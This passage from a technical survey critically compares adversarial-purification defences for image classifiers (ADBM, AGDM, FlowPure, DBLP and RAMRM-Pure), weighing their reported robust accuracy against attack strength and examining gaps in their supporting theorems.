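| SVHN | 49.7 | 54.9 | 23.07 | 47.9 | 64.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 34.0 | 37.8 | 25.45 | 29.3 | 38.41 |
| ImageNet-100 | 45.4 | 48.4 | 26.0 | 25.2 | 50.3 |

Clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 also rose, from 77.3% to 79.5%, so part of the 3-point gain probably comes from better reconstructions. ADBM's ℓ∞ score on that dataset is only half the robust classifier's.

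### Which attacks count

Whether ADBM or the robust classifier does better on CIFAR-10 depends on the mix of attacks. ADBM averages 53.5% and the robust classifier 36.06% when ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks are weighted equally. The robust classifier comes out ahead if ℓ∞ attacks make up more than about 62% of the total and the rest are split evenly between ℓ1 and ℓ2.

However, an attacker who can choose the type would not split attacks evenly. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, therefore emphasise union accuracy, the share of images that survive every type. It cannot exceed the lowest single score, so it is at most 8.48% for the robust classifier and at most 47.7% for ADBM. Classifiers trained for one type of limit are commonly weak against others. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models and found that their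 worst score across several types of limit was on average 23.5 points below their ℓ∞ score. ℓ1 attacks were consistently the most damaging for ℓ∞-trained models.

*ADBM* compares its purifier only with classifiers trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Since the purifier was also trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, this is a fair test of how well each defence copes with unseen attacks. But a defender who already expects ℓ1 attacks can train against them, so the comparison is a poor guide in that case.

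Croce and Hein showed that this takes little extra training. They fine-tuned a robust WideResNet-70-16 for three passes over the data, using either an ℓ1 or an ℓ∞ attack for each batch and favoring the type the network handled worse. Accuracy against ℓ1 attacks rose from 8.1% to 58.3%, while accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks fell from 65.6% to 54.3%. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) improved on this slightly by also training the network to give similar predictions for the two kinds of attack on the same image.

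| System | Clean | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ1 12 | Union with ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADBM | 91.9 | 47.7 | 49.6 | not reported |
| Croce and Hein's method, as retested by Jiang and Singh | 89.6 | 54.4 | 58.0 | 51.6 |
| Jiang and Singh's method | 90.6 | 54.7 | 57.9 | 53.3 |

Both fine-tuned classifiers beat ADBM by about 7 points under ℓ∞ attacks and 8 under ℓ1, with slightly lower clean accuracy. Their ℓ2 scores aren't comparable with ADBM's because their attacks were limited to a perturbation size of 0.5 instead of 1. Extra training images account for some of their lead. A smaller network that Croce and Hein fine-tuned without extra images reached 49.3% under ℓ∞ attacks and 51.2% under ℓ1, barely above ADBM, with clean accuracy about 4 points lower than ADBM's. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports that training on several attacks also raised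 average CIFAR-10 accuracy under ℓp attacks, from 31% to between 53% and 54%.

Training a classifier to resist more attacks usually reduces its accuracy somewhat against the original one. When Croce and Hein fine-tuned the same WideResNet-70-16 against ℓ1 attacks alone, its ℓ1 accuracy rose to 70.2% but its ℓ∞ accuracy fell to 33.9%. ADBM's training improved accuracy against both known and unseen attacks, though it started from a much lower ℓ∞ accuracy than the classifier did.

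ADBM's main remaining advantage would be against attacks that nobody anticipated. Training a classifier on several attack types helps against these, but its accuracy remains low. Croce and Hein tested classifiers on eight unseen attacks, including patches, picture frames, fog and snow. A classifier trained on ℓ∞ attacks classified 2.0% of images correctly under all eight, and one trained on both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks classified 15.9% correctly. ADBM has not been tested on the same eight attacks, so it is hard to say which approach is better against them.

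### Black-box attacks and other classifiers

ADBM does best against attackers who don't know about the purifier and can't compute its gradients. Li and colleagues ran the same three query attacks and one transferred attack on CIFAR-10 as on SVHN, all at the usual ℓ∞ limit. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy was 90.98% for ADBM, 90.49% for DiffPure and 82.67% for Wang, Pang and colleagues' robust classifier. On SVHN, the averages were 93.21%, 92.20% and 77.84%. (The paper lists 81.38% for the robust classifier on SVHN, but that figure appears to include its clean accuracy.)

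ADBM's lead over DiffPure is tiny here because DiffPure's accuracy under attack was already close to its clean accuracy. Both purifiers also benefit from their random outputs, so an attacker who repeated each query and averaged the answers might do better.

On ImageNet-100, ADBM also scored 0.5 to 4.3 points above DiffPure under four black-box attacks without the usual ℓp limits. One of these attacks recolours the image, one makes patch-like changes, and two use a diffusion model to produce natural-looking alterations. Under the patch-like attack, ADBM scored 42.7%, DiffPure 38.4%, and the better of two robust classifiers 29.4%.

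The trained purifier can also protect classifiers that were not used in its training. The table gives average robust accuracy (%) over the three white-box attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Classifier | DiffPure | ADBM trained with WideResNet-70-16 | ADBM trained with this classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 48.8 | 52.9 | 53.1 |
| Vision transformer | 39.5 | 43.2 | 45.1 |

Nearly all of the gain carried over to the smaller WideResNet, and about two thirds of it to the vision transformer. A defender with several classifiers could therefore train one purifier for all of them and lose only a little robustness.

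### What the theorems leave unproved

Li and colleagues also give two theorems in support of ADBM. The first concerns a purifier that uses a single DDIM step. If the training loss for an image and its perturbation is at most η, the purified image x̂₀ satisfies:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\,\|\hat x_0-x_0\|^2\;\le\;\frac{T\,(1-\bar\alpha_T)}{\bar\alpha_T}\;\eta$$

For T = 100, the factor in front of η is about 11.5. The fraction (1 − ᾱ_T)/ᾱ_T converts an error in the predicted noise into an error in the image. The extra T is needed because η averages over all the noise levels, and the whole error might occur at the one level the purifier uses. If the loss were zero, the purifier would recover the clean image exactly. Nie and colleagues' bound for DiffPure can't guarantee exact recovery, because it is always larger than the perturbation.

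In practice the loss on new images can't reach zero, because noise destroys detail that the diffusion model can only estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that the mean squared error is 0.05 per pixel value. The bound then allows a typical error of about 97 on the 0–255 scale, so it is of little use for judging a defence against changes of 8.

The theorem also assumes that the loss is small for the perturbation the attacker submits. Training reduces the average loss on training images, using perturbations found in three PGD steps against earlier versions of the network. An attacker targets the finished network with new images and can take hundreds of steps. A worst-case guarantee would need a small loss for every permitted δ, which the training does not ensure. Even a purified image very close to the original could fool the classifier, because tiny changes can make a standard classifier fail.

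The second theorem states that, with infinitely many denoising steps, ADBM is more likely than DiffPure to turn an attacked image back into a clean one. It assumes that denoising exactly reverses the noising process, which would require a perfectly trained network, and it doesn't quantify the difference. The proof also uses the same perturbation against both purifiers, whereas a real attacker would look for a new one against each, so the theorem doesn't establish that ADBM is more robust under a worst-case attack. There is also a gap in the proof, which drops a normalising factor from each probability before subtracting one from the other, although these factors need not be equal.

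## Guiding an unmodified diffusion model with a robust classifier: AGDM

The adversarial guided diffusion model (AGDM) leaves the diffusion model and the final classifier unchanged. It adds a third network, an adversarially trained classifier called the guide, whose gradients steer each denoising step. On CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ limit, AGDM kept 64.06% accuracy under PGD+EOT. That is 17 points more than DiffPure, but slightly less than the 66.01% of a robust classifier with no purifier. The guide's own accuracy on attacked images isn't reported, so it is unclear how much the diffusion model adds to the guide's robustness, if anything.

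### How classifier guidance works

Dhariwal and Nichol used classifier guidance in 2021 to make a diffusion model generate images of a chosen class. In an ordinary denoising step, the diffusion model supplies a mean μ and a variance Σ, and the sampler draws the next, slightly cleaner image from a Gaussian with those values. To get a cat, the sampler should prefer images that are both plausible to the diffusion model and likely to be cats according to a classifier. Bayes' rule combines the two preferences by multiplying them:

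$$p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,\,y)\;\propto\;p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\;p(y\mid x_{t-1})$$

Here y is the class "cat". For small changes to the image, the logarithm of the classifier's probability is close to a straight line with some gradient v. Multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a straight line moves its mean and leaves its variance alone, so the sampler draws from:

$$\mathcal{N}(\mu+\Sigma v,\;\Sigma)$$

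For example, at step 100 of the usual noise schedule, each denoising step adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of about 6 on the 0–255 scale (a variance of about 34). If raising one pixel value by 1 raises the log-probability of "cat" by 0.03, guidance raises the mean for that pixel value by 34 × 0.03, or about 1. This adjustment is recomputed at every step from a new gradient.

Guidance appeals to designers of purifiers because the noise added to drown out an attack also destroys detail the classifier needs. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced GDMP, a purifier that uses the attacked image as its guide, shifting the image being purified towards it at each step. The attacked image still looks like the original, so this helps preserve the original content, but according to the paper, too strong a shift preserves the attack as well.

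In *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues used an ordinary classifier as the guide to limit the loss of information that matters for the prediction. But an attacker can fool an ordinary classifier, and its gradients may then push the image towards the wrong class. Zhang and colleagues note that their method could be combined with adversarial training. One way to do this is to adversarially train the guide, as AGDM does.

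### Training the guide

Lin and colleagues introduced AGDM in *Robust Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. They train the guide f_φ, a separate network from the final classifier, to minimise:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,L\big(f_\phi(x),\,y\big)\;+\;\lambda\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\,D\big(f_\phi(x),\,f_\phi(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the usual classification loss on the clean image. For the second, the trainer looks for the permitted change δ that most alters the guide's output, and D measures how much the output changes. Lin and colleagues set D to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, when they compare this loss with AToP's.

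The first term trains the guide to classify a picture of a cat as "cat". The second trains it to give nearly the same output after an attack, whether or not that output is correct. This is the TRADES form of adversarial training. The weight λ balances the two terms, and Lin and colleagues set it to 6.

AToP computes its classification loss on attacked images. Lin and colleagues argue that this lowers accuracy on clean images, so they put the clean image back into the classification term.

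The formula doesn't include the diffusion model, which is combined with the guide only when the defence is in use. To find δ, the trainer backpropagates through the guide alone, as in adversarial training of any other classifier. AGDM therefore avoids the repeated passes through the denoising chain that made AToP impractical with a diffusion model.

This separation has two drawbacks. First, training never attacks the complete system, so it does not search for changes that survive guided denoising. Second, the guide is not trained on noised images, although it has to supply gradients for them. Dhariwal and Nichol trained their classifier on noised images for this reason. At step 100, the noise has a standard deviation of about 41, while the guide has learned to tolerate changes of perhaps 8.

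### One guided denoising step

AGDM first noises the attacked image x′ to step t*, exactly as DiffPure does. From there, each step draws the next image from:

$$\mathcal{N}\big(\mu+s\,\Sigma\,(v-w),\;\Sigma\big)$$

Here v is again the gradient of the log-probability that the classifier, now the guide, gives to class y. The new term w is the gradient of D(f_φ(x′), f_φ(x_t)), the difference between the guide's output for the attacked input and its output for the current noisy image x_t. Both gradients are with respect to x_t. The scale s adjusts the strength of both kinds of guidance, and Lin and colleagues leave it at 1. Suppose that x′ is an attacked cat and the purifier has reached step 60:

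1. The diffusion model looks at the noisy image x₆₀ and supplies μ and Σ for step 59.
2. The guide computes how each pixel value of x₆₀ affects the probability of class y. The shift along v moves the image towards that class.
3. The guide compares its output for x₆₀ with its output for x′. The shift against w makes the two outputs more alike.
4. The sampler adds both shifts to μ, adds fresh noise and passes the result on to the next step.

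After the last step, a standard classifier labels the purified image.

Step 3 resembles GDMP's guidance, but it compares the guide's outputs instead of the pixels. GDMP's target is the attacked image, which includes the attacker's changes. AGDM instead uses the guide's output for the attacked image, which should be almost the same as its output for the clean one if the guide's training has worked. If the guide were an ordinary classifier, the target could be "dog", and both terms might then lead the purifier away from the cat.

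The defender doesn't know the correct label, so y can't be the true class. Lin and colleagues describe this term as the guide's own label prediction, but they don't specify whether the guide predicts from x′ or from the partly denoised image. If it predicts from x′, both terms pull the image towards the guide's prediction for the attacked input.

The derivation also assumes that the label and the attacked image are independent given x_t. This isn't strictly true, because an attacker uses the label to choose the perturbation. Lin and colleagues also describe their probability for the second term as heuristic. The update may still work well, but its justification from Bayes' rule is weaker than that of ordinary classifier guidance.

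### Results on CIFAR-10

With a WideResNet-28-10 as the final classifier, AGDM reached 90.82% clean accuracy and 78.12% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Its robust accuracy was 64.06% under PGD+EOT, which is the better test of a diffusion purifier. The table shows Lin and colleagues' PGD+EOT comparison at the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, in percent. Lee and Kim's purifier is the version of DiffPure that repeats purification over several rounds and combines ten runs.

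| System | Clean, WideResNet-28-10 | Robust, WideResNet-28-10 | Robust, WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDMP | 93.50 | 24.06 | not reported |
| DiffPure | 90.07 | 46.84 | 51.13 |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 90.16 | 55.82 | 56.88 |
| AGDM | 90.42 | 64.06 | 66.41 |
| Most robust classifier listed, no purifier | 87.51 | 66.01 | 69.97 |

AGDM improves on DiffPure by 17 points with the smaller classifier and 15 with the larger one, without lowering clean accuracy. These gains are far larger than ADDT's 7 points or ADBM's 5.5, and too large to be sampling error with 512 test images.

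AGDM compares less favourably with robust classifiers. With the smaller network, the 2-point difference in robust accuracy could be due to chance, and AGDM is about 3 points more accurate on clean images. With the larger network, the robust classifier is 3.6 points more accurate under attack and also more accurate on clean images (92.22% against 90.43%). AGDM therefore brings a diffusion purifier roughly up to the level of 2021 adversarial training, but requires much more computation per image.

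The two AGDM scores come from slightly different defences. Lin and colleagues noised images to step 70 for AutoAttack and to step 100 for PGD+EOT. Less noise generally makes a diffusion purifier less robust, so the version that scored 78.12% under AutoAttack might well have scored below 64.06% under PGD+EOT.

### The claim to the best worst-case score

Lin and colleagues judge each defence by the lower of its two scores. They conclude that AGDM beats all the robust classifiers and purifiers they compared it with, but their tables don't support this for ℓ∞ attacks.

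The chart behind the claim covers WideResNet-28-10 networks and includes three robust classifiers from 2020 to 2022. Against those three, the claim holds only narrowly. AGDM's lower score is 64.06%. The average lead that Lin and colleagues report for AGDM implies that the classifier with 66.01% under PGD has about 63.4% under AutoAttack. Another has 64.95% under PGD and 61.04% on RobustBench. AGDM's lead over the first of these is less than a point, well inside the standard error of about 2 points.

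But their AutoAttack comparison also lists two newer robust classifiers, at 70.69% and 71.07%, that are missing from the chart. PGD would be unlikely to lower those scores, because robust classifiers usually do better under PGD than AutoAttack. The two classifiers' worst-case scores should therefore be about 7 points above AGDM's.

The classifier that reaches 70.69% is a WideResNet-70-16, so it has an advantage in size. But AGDM reaches at most 66.41% even with a classifier of that architecture.

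The claim is better supported for ℓ2 attacks with a limit of 0.5. AGDM scored 86.84% under AutoAttack and 85.55% under PGD+EOT, while the best robust classifier in the same tables scored 83.68% under AutoAttack. A larger robust classifier reaches 84.86%, about a point below the PGD+EOT score of AGDM with a larger network, so I would call the comparison a tie.

Lin and colleagues also average the results of the two attacks, which puts AGDM 6.39 points ahead of the next-best defence under the ℓ∞ limit. This average is not a useful measure, because a defence scores higher when an attack fails to find its weaknesses, and AutoAttack often misses those of diffusion purifiers.

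### ImageNet and unseen attacks

On ImageNet, AGDM beat the robust classifiers in the comparison. The final classifier was a ResNet-50, and the attack was PGD+EOT with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255.

| System | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Best robust classifier listed | 63.86 | 39.11 |
| DiffPure | 71.48 | 38.71 |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 70.74 | 42.15 |
| AGDM | 68.75 | 45.90 |

On ImageNet, AGDM gains 7 points over DiffPure. This is less than half of its gain on CIFAR-10, but ADDT gained almost nothing on ImageNet. The robust classifiers AGDM is compared with date from 2019 and 2020, so a current one would be harder to beat.

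Lin and colleagues present AGDM as a way to ease the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. The trade-off is still visible on ImageNet, where AGDM has the highest robust accuracy of the three purifiers and the lowest clean accuracy. Increasing λ on CIFAR-10 also raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy.

AGDM doesn't seem to have inherited adversarial training's weakness against unseen attacks from its guide. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, it kept 78.1% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, 79.6% under ℓ2 attacks with a limit of 1, and 59.4% under StAdv. DiffPure scored 8.1, 8.7 and 4.4 points lower. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 figures come from AutoAttack and are probably much too high for both purifiers, and the StAdv gain could be chance.

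A ResNet-50 trained against ℓ∞ attacks, with no purifier, keeps less than 20% accuracy under the same ℓ2 attack and even less under StAdv. Lin and colleagues don't state which type of attack the guide was trained on, but if it was ℓ∞, the guide can hardly be the main source of AGDM's accuracy against ℓ2 and StAdv attacks, and most of that accuracy must come from the noise and the denoising.

### How much comes from the guide

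Under ℓ∞ attacks, all of AGDM's robustness could come from its guide, an adversarially trained classifier. AGDM already runs this classifier on the attacked image to compute f_φ(x′), so a defender could use that output as the answer and skip the diffusion model.

That could be better or worse than AGDM, depending on the guide's own robust accuracy, and Lin and colleagues don't give its architecture or training data either. The original TRADES network scores 53.08% under AutoAttack at this limit. If the guide is about that good, the diffusion model adds 11 points to reach AGDM's 64.06%, but if the guide is as good as the 66.01% classifier in the table, the diffusion model adds nothing to robustness.

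Even in the favourable case, the two defences overlap a lot. Under attack, a standard classifier would get nearly all images wrong, while DiffPure classifies 46.84% correctly. If DiffPure corrected the same share of the errors made by a guide with 53.08% accuracy, the hybrid would reach about 75%.

Running AutoAttack on a single deterministic network would give the missing number. This test is routine and takes far less computation than the attacks Lin and colleagues ran on the purifier.

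A different question is whether the guide has to be robust, or whether any classifier would do. The best evidence is a comparison of three kinds of guidance under AutoAttack, in percent:

| Guidance | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (DiffPure) | 71.03 | 78.58 | 42.19 |
| Ordinary classifier (Zhang and colleagues) | 73.05 | 83.13 | 40.62 |
| Robust classifier (AGDM) | 78.12 | 86.84 | 46.09 |

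Using an ordinary classifier as the guide gives 2 of the 7 points that AGDM gains on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks, more than half of the gain under ℓ2 attacks, and no gain on CIFAR-100. The robust guide does better in all three settings, which fits the finding that a larger λ makes the system more robust. But these results again come from AutoAttack, and the methods differ in more than how the guide was trained.

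Lin and colleagues report no PGD+EOT result for guidance by an ordinary classifier. They use GDMP as their example of non-robust guidance, and they attribute the 22.78 points by which it trails DiffPure to that guidance. But GDMP's guidance does not use a classifier, and GDMP also purifies each image in several consecutive rounds, so the guidance may not explain the whole difference.

Lee and Kim made a cleaner comparison within GDMP. They tested several types of guidance under an attack with full gradients, and GDMP was most robust with no guidance, as *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) reports. This supports Lin and colleagues' general point that careless guidance can do harm, but it doesn't show how much of AGDM's gain comes from adversarially training the guide.

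The size of the gain is also hard to explain from the published formula. Suppose a permitted attack can change the guide's log-probability for a class by at most 3, a 20-fold change in probability. An attack that moves all 3,072 pixel values by 8 changes the log-probability by roughly 8 times the sum of the absolute gradients, so that sum can be at most about 0.4, an average of 0.00012 per pixel value.

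Over 100 denoising steps, the variances add up to about 1,800, so with s = 1 the first guidance term moves an average pixel value by about 1,800 × 0.00012, or 0.2, over the whole purification. The second term is probably of similar size. The attacker can move the same pixel value by 8. A more robust classifier has even smaller gradients, so its guidance changes the image less.

This estimate is rough and could be wrong for innocent reasons. The guide may have much steeper gradients on noised images, which its training did not cover, or the implementation may scale the gradients differently from the formula. Later denoising steps may also amplify a small early change.

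Part of the gain may come from a weaker attack. A proper attack on AGDM has to differentiate through the guidance, which already contains gradients of the guiding classifier, so it needs second derivatives. Lin and colleagues follow Lee and Kim's recommendations for PGD+EOT but don't describe how their attack handles the guidance. Earlier attacks on MimicDiffusion, another guided purifier, left out the gradients through the guidance, and most of its weakness appeared only when Kassis and colleagues restored them.

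Two more runs of the same PGD+EOT attack would distinguish between these explanations, if the attack includes the gradients through the guidance. The first would attack a version trained with λ = 0, which makes the guide an ordinary classifier and changes nothing else. The second would keep the robust guide but set s to 0 during purification, which reduces AGDM to DiffPure and tests whether the attack is as strong as Lee and Kim's.

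## Training flow, distilled and masked purifiers on attacks: FlowPure, DBLP and RAMRM-Pure

FlowPure, DBLP and RAMRM-Pure train newer kinds of generative purifier on attacked images. The best evidence that this helps comes from RAMRM-Pure, where it raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.57% to 62.13% under a strong PGD+EOT attack, though there are reasons to doubt part of that gain. FlowPure's attack-trained version is 92% accurate when the attacker targets only the classifier, but about 1% accurate when the attack includes the purifier. DBLP reports 75.6% accuracy on ImageNet, probably also under attacks that didn't include the purifier.

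FlowPure, DBLP and RAMRM-Pure all train on attacks, but none generates new attacks against the purifier as it changes, so none is adversarial training in the strict sense. FlowPure trains on attacks against the classifier alone, and DBLP trains on attacks against an image decoder and the classifier. RAMRM-Pure attacks the purifier and classifier together, but only once, before fine-tuning starts.

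### FlowPure: learning to subtract the attack

Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *FlowPure*, replace the diffusion model with a continuous normalizing flow. This is a network that moves an image along a path by predicting, at each moment, how fast every pixel value should change. The training data are pairs of an attacked image x′ = x + δ and its clean original x. The trainer picks a random point on the straight line between them and fits the predicted velocity v to the direction of the clean image:

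$$x_t=(1-t)\,x'+t\,x,\qquad L=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t,t)-(x-x')\big\|^2$$

Since x − x′ = −δ, the network learns to predict the attacker's change with the sign reversed. If an attack raised a pixel value by 8, the correct velocity is −8, and ten steps of −0.8 undo the change. The purifier adds no noise, and it should leave a clean image unchanged because the correct velocity is zero.

One version of FlowPure trains on ten-step PGD attacks with random ℓ∞ limits of up to about 13/255, and another trains on CW attacks. A third, the Gaussian version, trains without attacks. It learns to turn noise into images and then works much like DiffPure, with ten denoising steps.

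The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 with a standard WideResNet-28-10. The PGD and CW columns show accuracy under attacks on the classifier alone, while BPDA and DiffHammer target the whole system. PGD, BPDA and DiffHammer use the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Scores for the random purifiers are averages over ten runs.

| System | Clean | PGD | CW | BPDA | DiffHammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
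| Classifier alone | 95.81 | 0.04 | 0.00 | – | – |
| FlowPure, trained on PGD | 96.00 | 92.23 | 91.45 | 13.34 | 1.17 |
| FlowPure, trained on CW | 95.96 | 87.33 | 94.36 | 23.43 | 1.11 |
| FlowPure, Gaussian | 89.60 | 88.81 | 89.44 | 73.95 | 43.12 |
| DiffPure | 89.99 | 89.10 | 89.82 | 71.74 | 40.64 |

Training the purifier on attacks works very well against an attacker who doesn't know about the purifier. It doesn't reduce clean accuracy, whereas the Gaussian version reduces it by 6 points. But the attack-trained versions offer almost no protection against an attacker who knows about the purifier.

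The DiffHammer test looks strong enough to support these conclusions. It ran for 50 attack steps with up to three restarts and used gradients through both networks, with the purifier shortened from ten steps to five. It used only five noise samples per attack step, but its result for DiffPure is slightly below the 42% to 48% that other groups found.

The collapse has at least two plausible causes. Training covered only changes that fool the classifier without the purifier, and an attacker who includes the purifier will look for different ones. The attack-trained versions are also deterministic, so the attacker never has to guess the noise. An ordinary DDIM purifier kept only 5% in Liu and colleagues' tests once the attacker knew its noise. The comparison with the Gaussian version can't separate these causes, because the two versions differ in training data, noise and network design. A version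 that trains on attacks and adds noise would help separate them, but Collaert and colleagues did not test one.

The PGD-trained version is also weak against unseen attacks, even those that don't account for the purifier. Its accuracy was 16.40% under an ℓ2 attack from AutoAttack, compared with 89.07% for the Gaussian version. ADBM, also trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, didn't have this weakness, probably because it still adds noise. On CIFAR-100, the PGD-trained version did worse than the Gaussian one even against the attack it was trained on (52.90% versus 59.57%), though its clean accuracy was 20 points higher.

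FlowPure takes 1.20 seconds to purify and classify a batch of 64 CIFAR-10 images on one graphics card, compared with 1.33 for DiffPure and 0.67 for ADBM.

### DBLP: a noise bridge in one or a few steps

*DBLP* (Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah, 2025) aims mainly for speed. It starts from Stable Diffusion, an image generator that works on a compressed version of the image called a latent. An encoder produces the latent and a decoder turns it back into pixels. *DBLP* then distils the generator into a consistency model, a network that maps any point in the denoising chain directly to its end.

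For the training data, DBLP applies ADBM's bridge, with the same formula, to latents instead of pixels. The loss has two parts:

$$L=d\big(f_\theta(\tilde z_t,t),\,f_{\theta^-}(\hat z_s,s)\big)+\lambda\,d\big(f_\theta(\tilde z_t,t),\,z\big)$$

Here z is the latent of the clean image, z̃_t is the bridge latent at step t, and d measures distance. A conventional solver computes ẑ_s, a less noisy latent at an earlier step s. The first term trains the model f_θ to map z̃_t to the same endpoint that f_θ⁻, a slowly updated copy of the model, reaches from ẑ_s. The second term pulls that endpoint towards z.

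The training attack is PGD against a ResNet-50, with 100 steps and a perturbation limit of 4/255. In the published formula, the attack changes the latent and backpropagates through the decoder and classifier but not the consistency model. A limit of 4/255 on a latent is not the same as 4/255 on pixels, and the paper doesn't explain how the two relate.

On ImageNet, DBLP classified 78.2% of clean images correctly, 75.6% under 100-step PGD at 4/255, and 74.8% under AutoAttack. Its training used the same kind of PGD attack against the same classifier. On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues report 58.4% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, 64.4% against ℓ1 and 59.4% against ℓ2.

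The paper doesn't describe averaging over noise draws or following gradients through the purifier in any of these tests, and the scores suggest that the attacks didn't include the purifier. Doubling both the perturbation limit and the number of PGD steps on ImageNet lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, to 74.2%. Diff-PGD, which uses a diffusion model to create adversarial examples, lowered it to 63.0% with the same limit of 8/255 and only ten steps.

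Better attacks could make a large difference here. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) measured only 22% robust accuracy for a DiffPure-style purifier with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 4/255, using full gradients and 20 noise draws. Huang and colleagues list DiffPure at 42.88% for the same classifier and limit.

An ablation shows roughly how much the attacked images add. Robust accuracy was 65.1% without distillation, 73.5% with ordinary consistency distillation, and 75.6% with the noise bridge. Training on attacks therefore added only about 2 points, even under this mild attack, and most of the improvement came from adapting the generator at all.

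DBLP also gives the model a map of the image's edges, which restores detail that fast purification loses. This added 1.4 points of robust accuracy. But the edge detector uses thresholds to classify pixels as edges, and this step has no useful gradient. A proper attack would have to replace it with a smooth approximation.

The method is impressively fast, taking about 0.2 seconds per ImageNet image compared with 53 for DiffPure in the same paper. This speed also makes a proper test feasible. If a forward and backward pass together take 0.6 seconds, the usual 4,000 gradient computations for each of 512 images would take about two weeks on one graphics card.

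### RAMRM-Pure: fine-tuning a masked purifier

Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, build a purifier from a masked reconstruction model, which hides patches of an image and fills them in from the visible ones. They found that even a small attack changes which visible patches the model relies on and makes the reconstruction much worse. AMRM-Pure uses this reconstruction error as a signal. It takes gradient steps on the pixels to lower the error, in the same way that PGD takes steps to raise a classifier's loss:

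$$x^{s}=\mathrm{clip}\Big(x^{s-1}-\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L_{\text{rec}}(x^{s-1})\Big)$$

The better of its two versions uses MaskDiT, a diffusion model trained with masks, and the results below are for that version.

RAMRM-Pure is the same purifier after fine-tuning. The trainer adds Gaussian noise to the training images and searches for changes that make the classifier fail after purification. Then the trainer updates the purifier to lower the classifier's loss on this fixed set of attacked images. AToP is similar, but it also keeps the purifier's original loss and generates new attacks throughout training.

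Dou and colleagues tested both versions using PGD+EOT with 200 steps, 20 noise draws and, by their description, exact gradients through the purifier and classifier. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after fine-tuning, with perturbations limited to 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet. For the last column, they used the same two models as in DiffPure, without the gradient steps on pixels.

| Dataset | Clean | Robust | Robust, used like DiffPure |
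|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.03 → 93.11 | 50.57 → 62.13 | 42.99 → 47.57 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.03 → 69.87 | 24.39 → 29.91 | 13.57 → 18.55 |
| SVHN | 94.91 → 95.39 | 46.57 → 55.90 | 40.07 → 45.19 |
| ImageNet | 75.52 → 79.52 | 32.29 → 36.87 | not reported |

The last column is probably the most reliable. It shows a gain of about 5 points on each of the three datasets, similar to the gains from ADBM and ADDT on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 score before fine-tuning, 42.99%, is also close to what several groups have measured for DiffPure, so the attack seems to work properly on this kind of purifier.

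The larger gain of 11.6 points is less certain, partly because it depends heavily on the number of purification steps:

| Steps | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMRM-Pure | 49.27 | 50.41 | 50.57 | 51.69 |
| RAMRM-Pure | 49.22 | 51.34 | 62.13 | 58.22 |

Fine-tuning made no difference at 15 steps, almost none at 20 and a large difference at 25, the number used for the headline result. Perhaps the fine-tuning used 25 steps and the purifier became specialised to that number. That wouldn't matter to a defender who always uses 25, but it would not explain why the purifier still works fairly well at 30 steps and not at 20.

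The gradients are a more serious concern because the purifier's update contains the sign function, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. Under the published formula, even an exact gradient would therefore leave out how the purifier responds to the attacker's change, much as BPDA with the identity function does. The implementation may well differ from the formula, because RAMRM-Pure scored 85.41% under BPDA but 62.13% under the main attack. Even so, an attack that replaces the sign function with a smoother function could lower the score further.

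Other purifiers that take gradient steps on the image have lost most of their measured robustness when attacks included those internal gradients. CLIPure's fell from about 90% to zero. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* reports a similar fall for an energy-based purifier on CIFAR-10, from 54.90% under BPDA with 20 noise draws to 6.08% with full gradients.

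Dou and colleagues designed an attack specifically for their purifier. The attack is meant to fool the classifier while keeping the reconstruction error low. It did less damage than the general attack, so we learn little from it about the purifier's weaknesses.

Taken at face value, the results show that the fine-tuning also helps against an unseen attack, with robust accuracy under ℓ2 attacks with a limit of 1 rising from 64.53% to 73.57%. The benefit carries over only partly to another classifier. With WideResNet-70-16, AMRM-Pure scored 52.07%, and a purifier fine-tuned with the smaller WideResNet-28-10 scored 58.37%. The best result with the larger classifier was 63.94%, apparently after fine-tuning with that classifier, so about half of the gain transferred.

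The paper compares RAMRM-Pure with robust classifiers only under AutoAttack, where it scores 75.83% on CIFAR-10 and the best robust classifier of the same architecture scores 63.35%. Under PGD+EOT, RAMRM-Pure scores 62.13%, slightly below that classifier's AutoAttack score. RAMRM-Pure is slower than DiffPure on small images, taking 29.7 seconds for a batch of 32 on CIFAR-10 compared with 12.4. On ImageNet it is somewhat faster, at 62.5 seconds compared with 81.5.

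### Later tests of ADBM and ADDT

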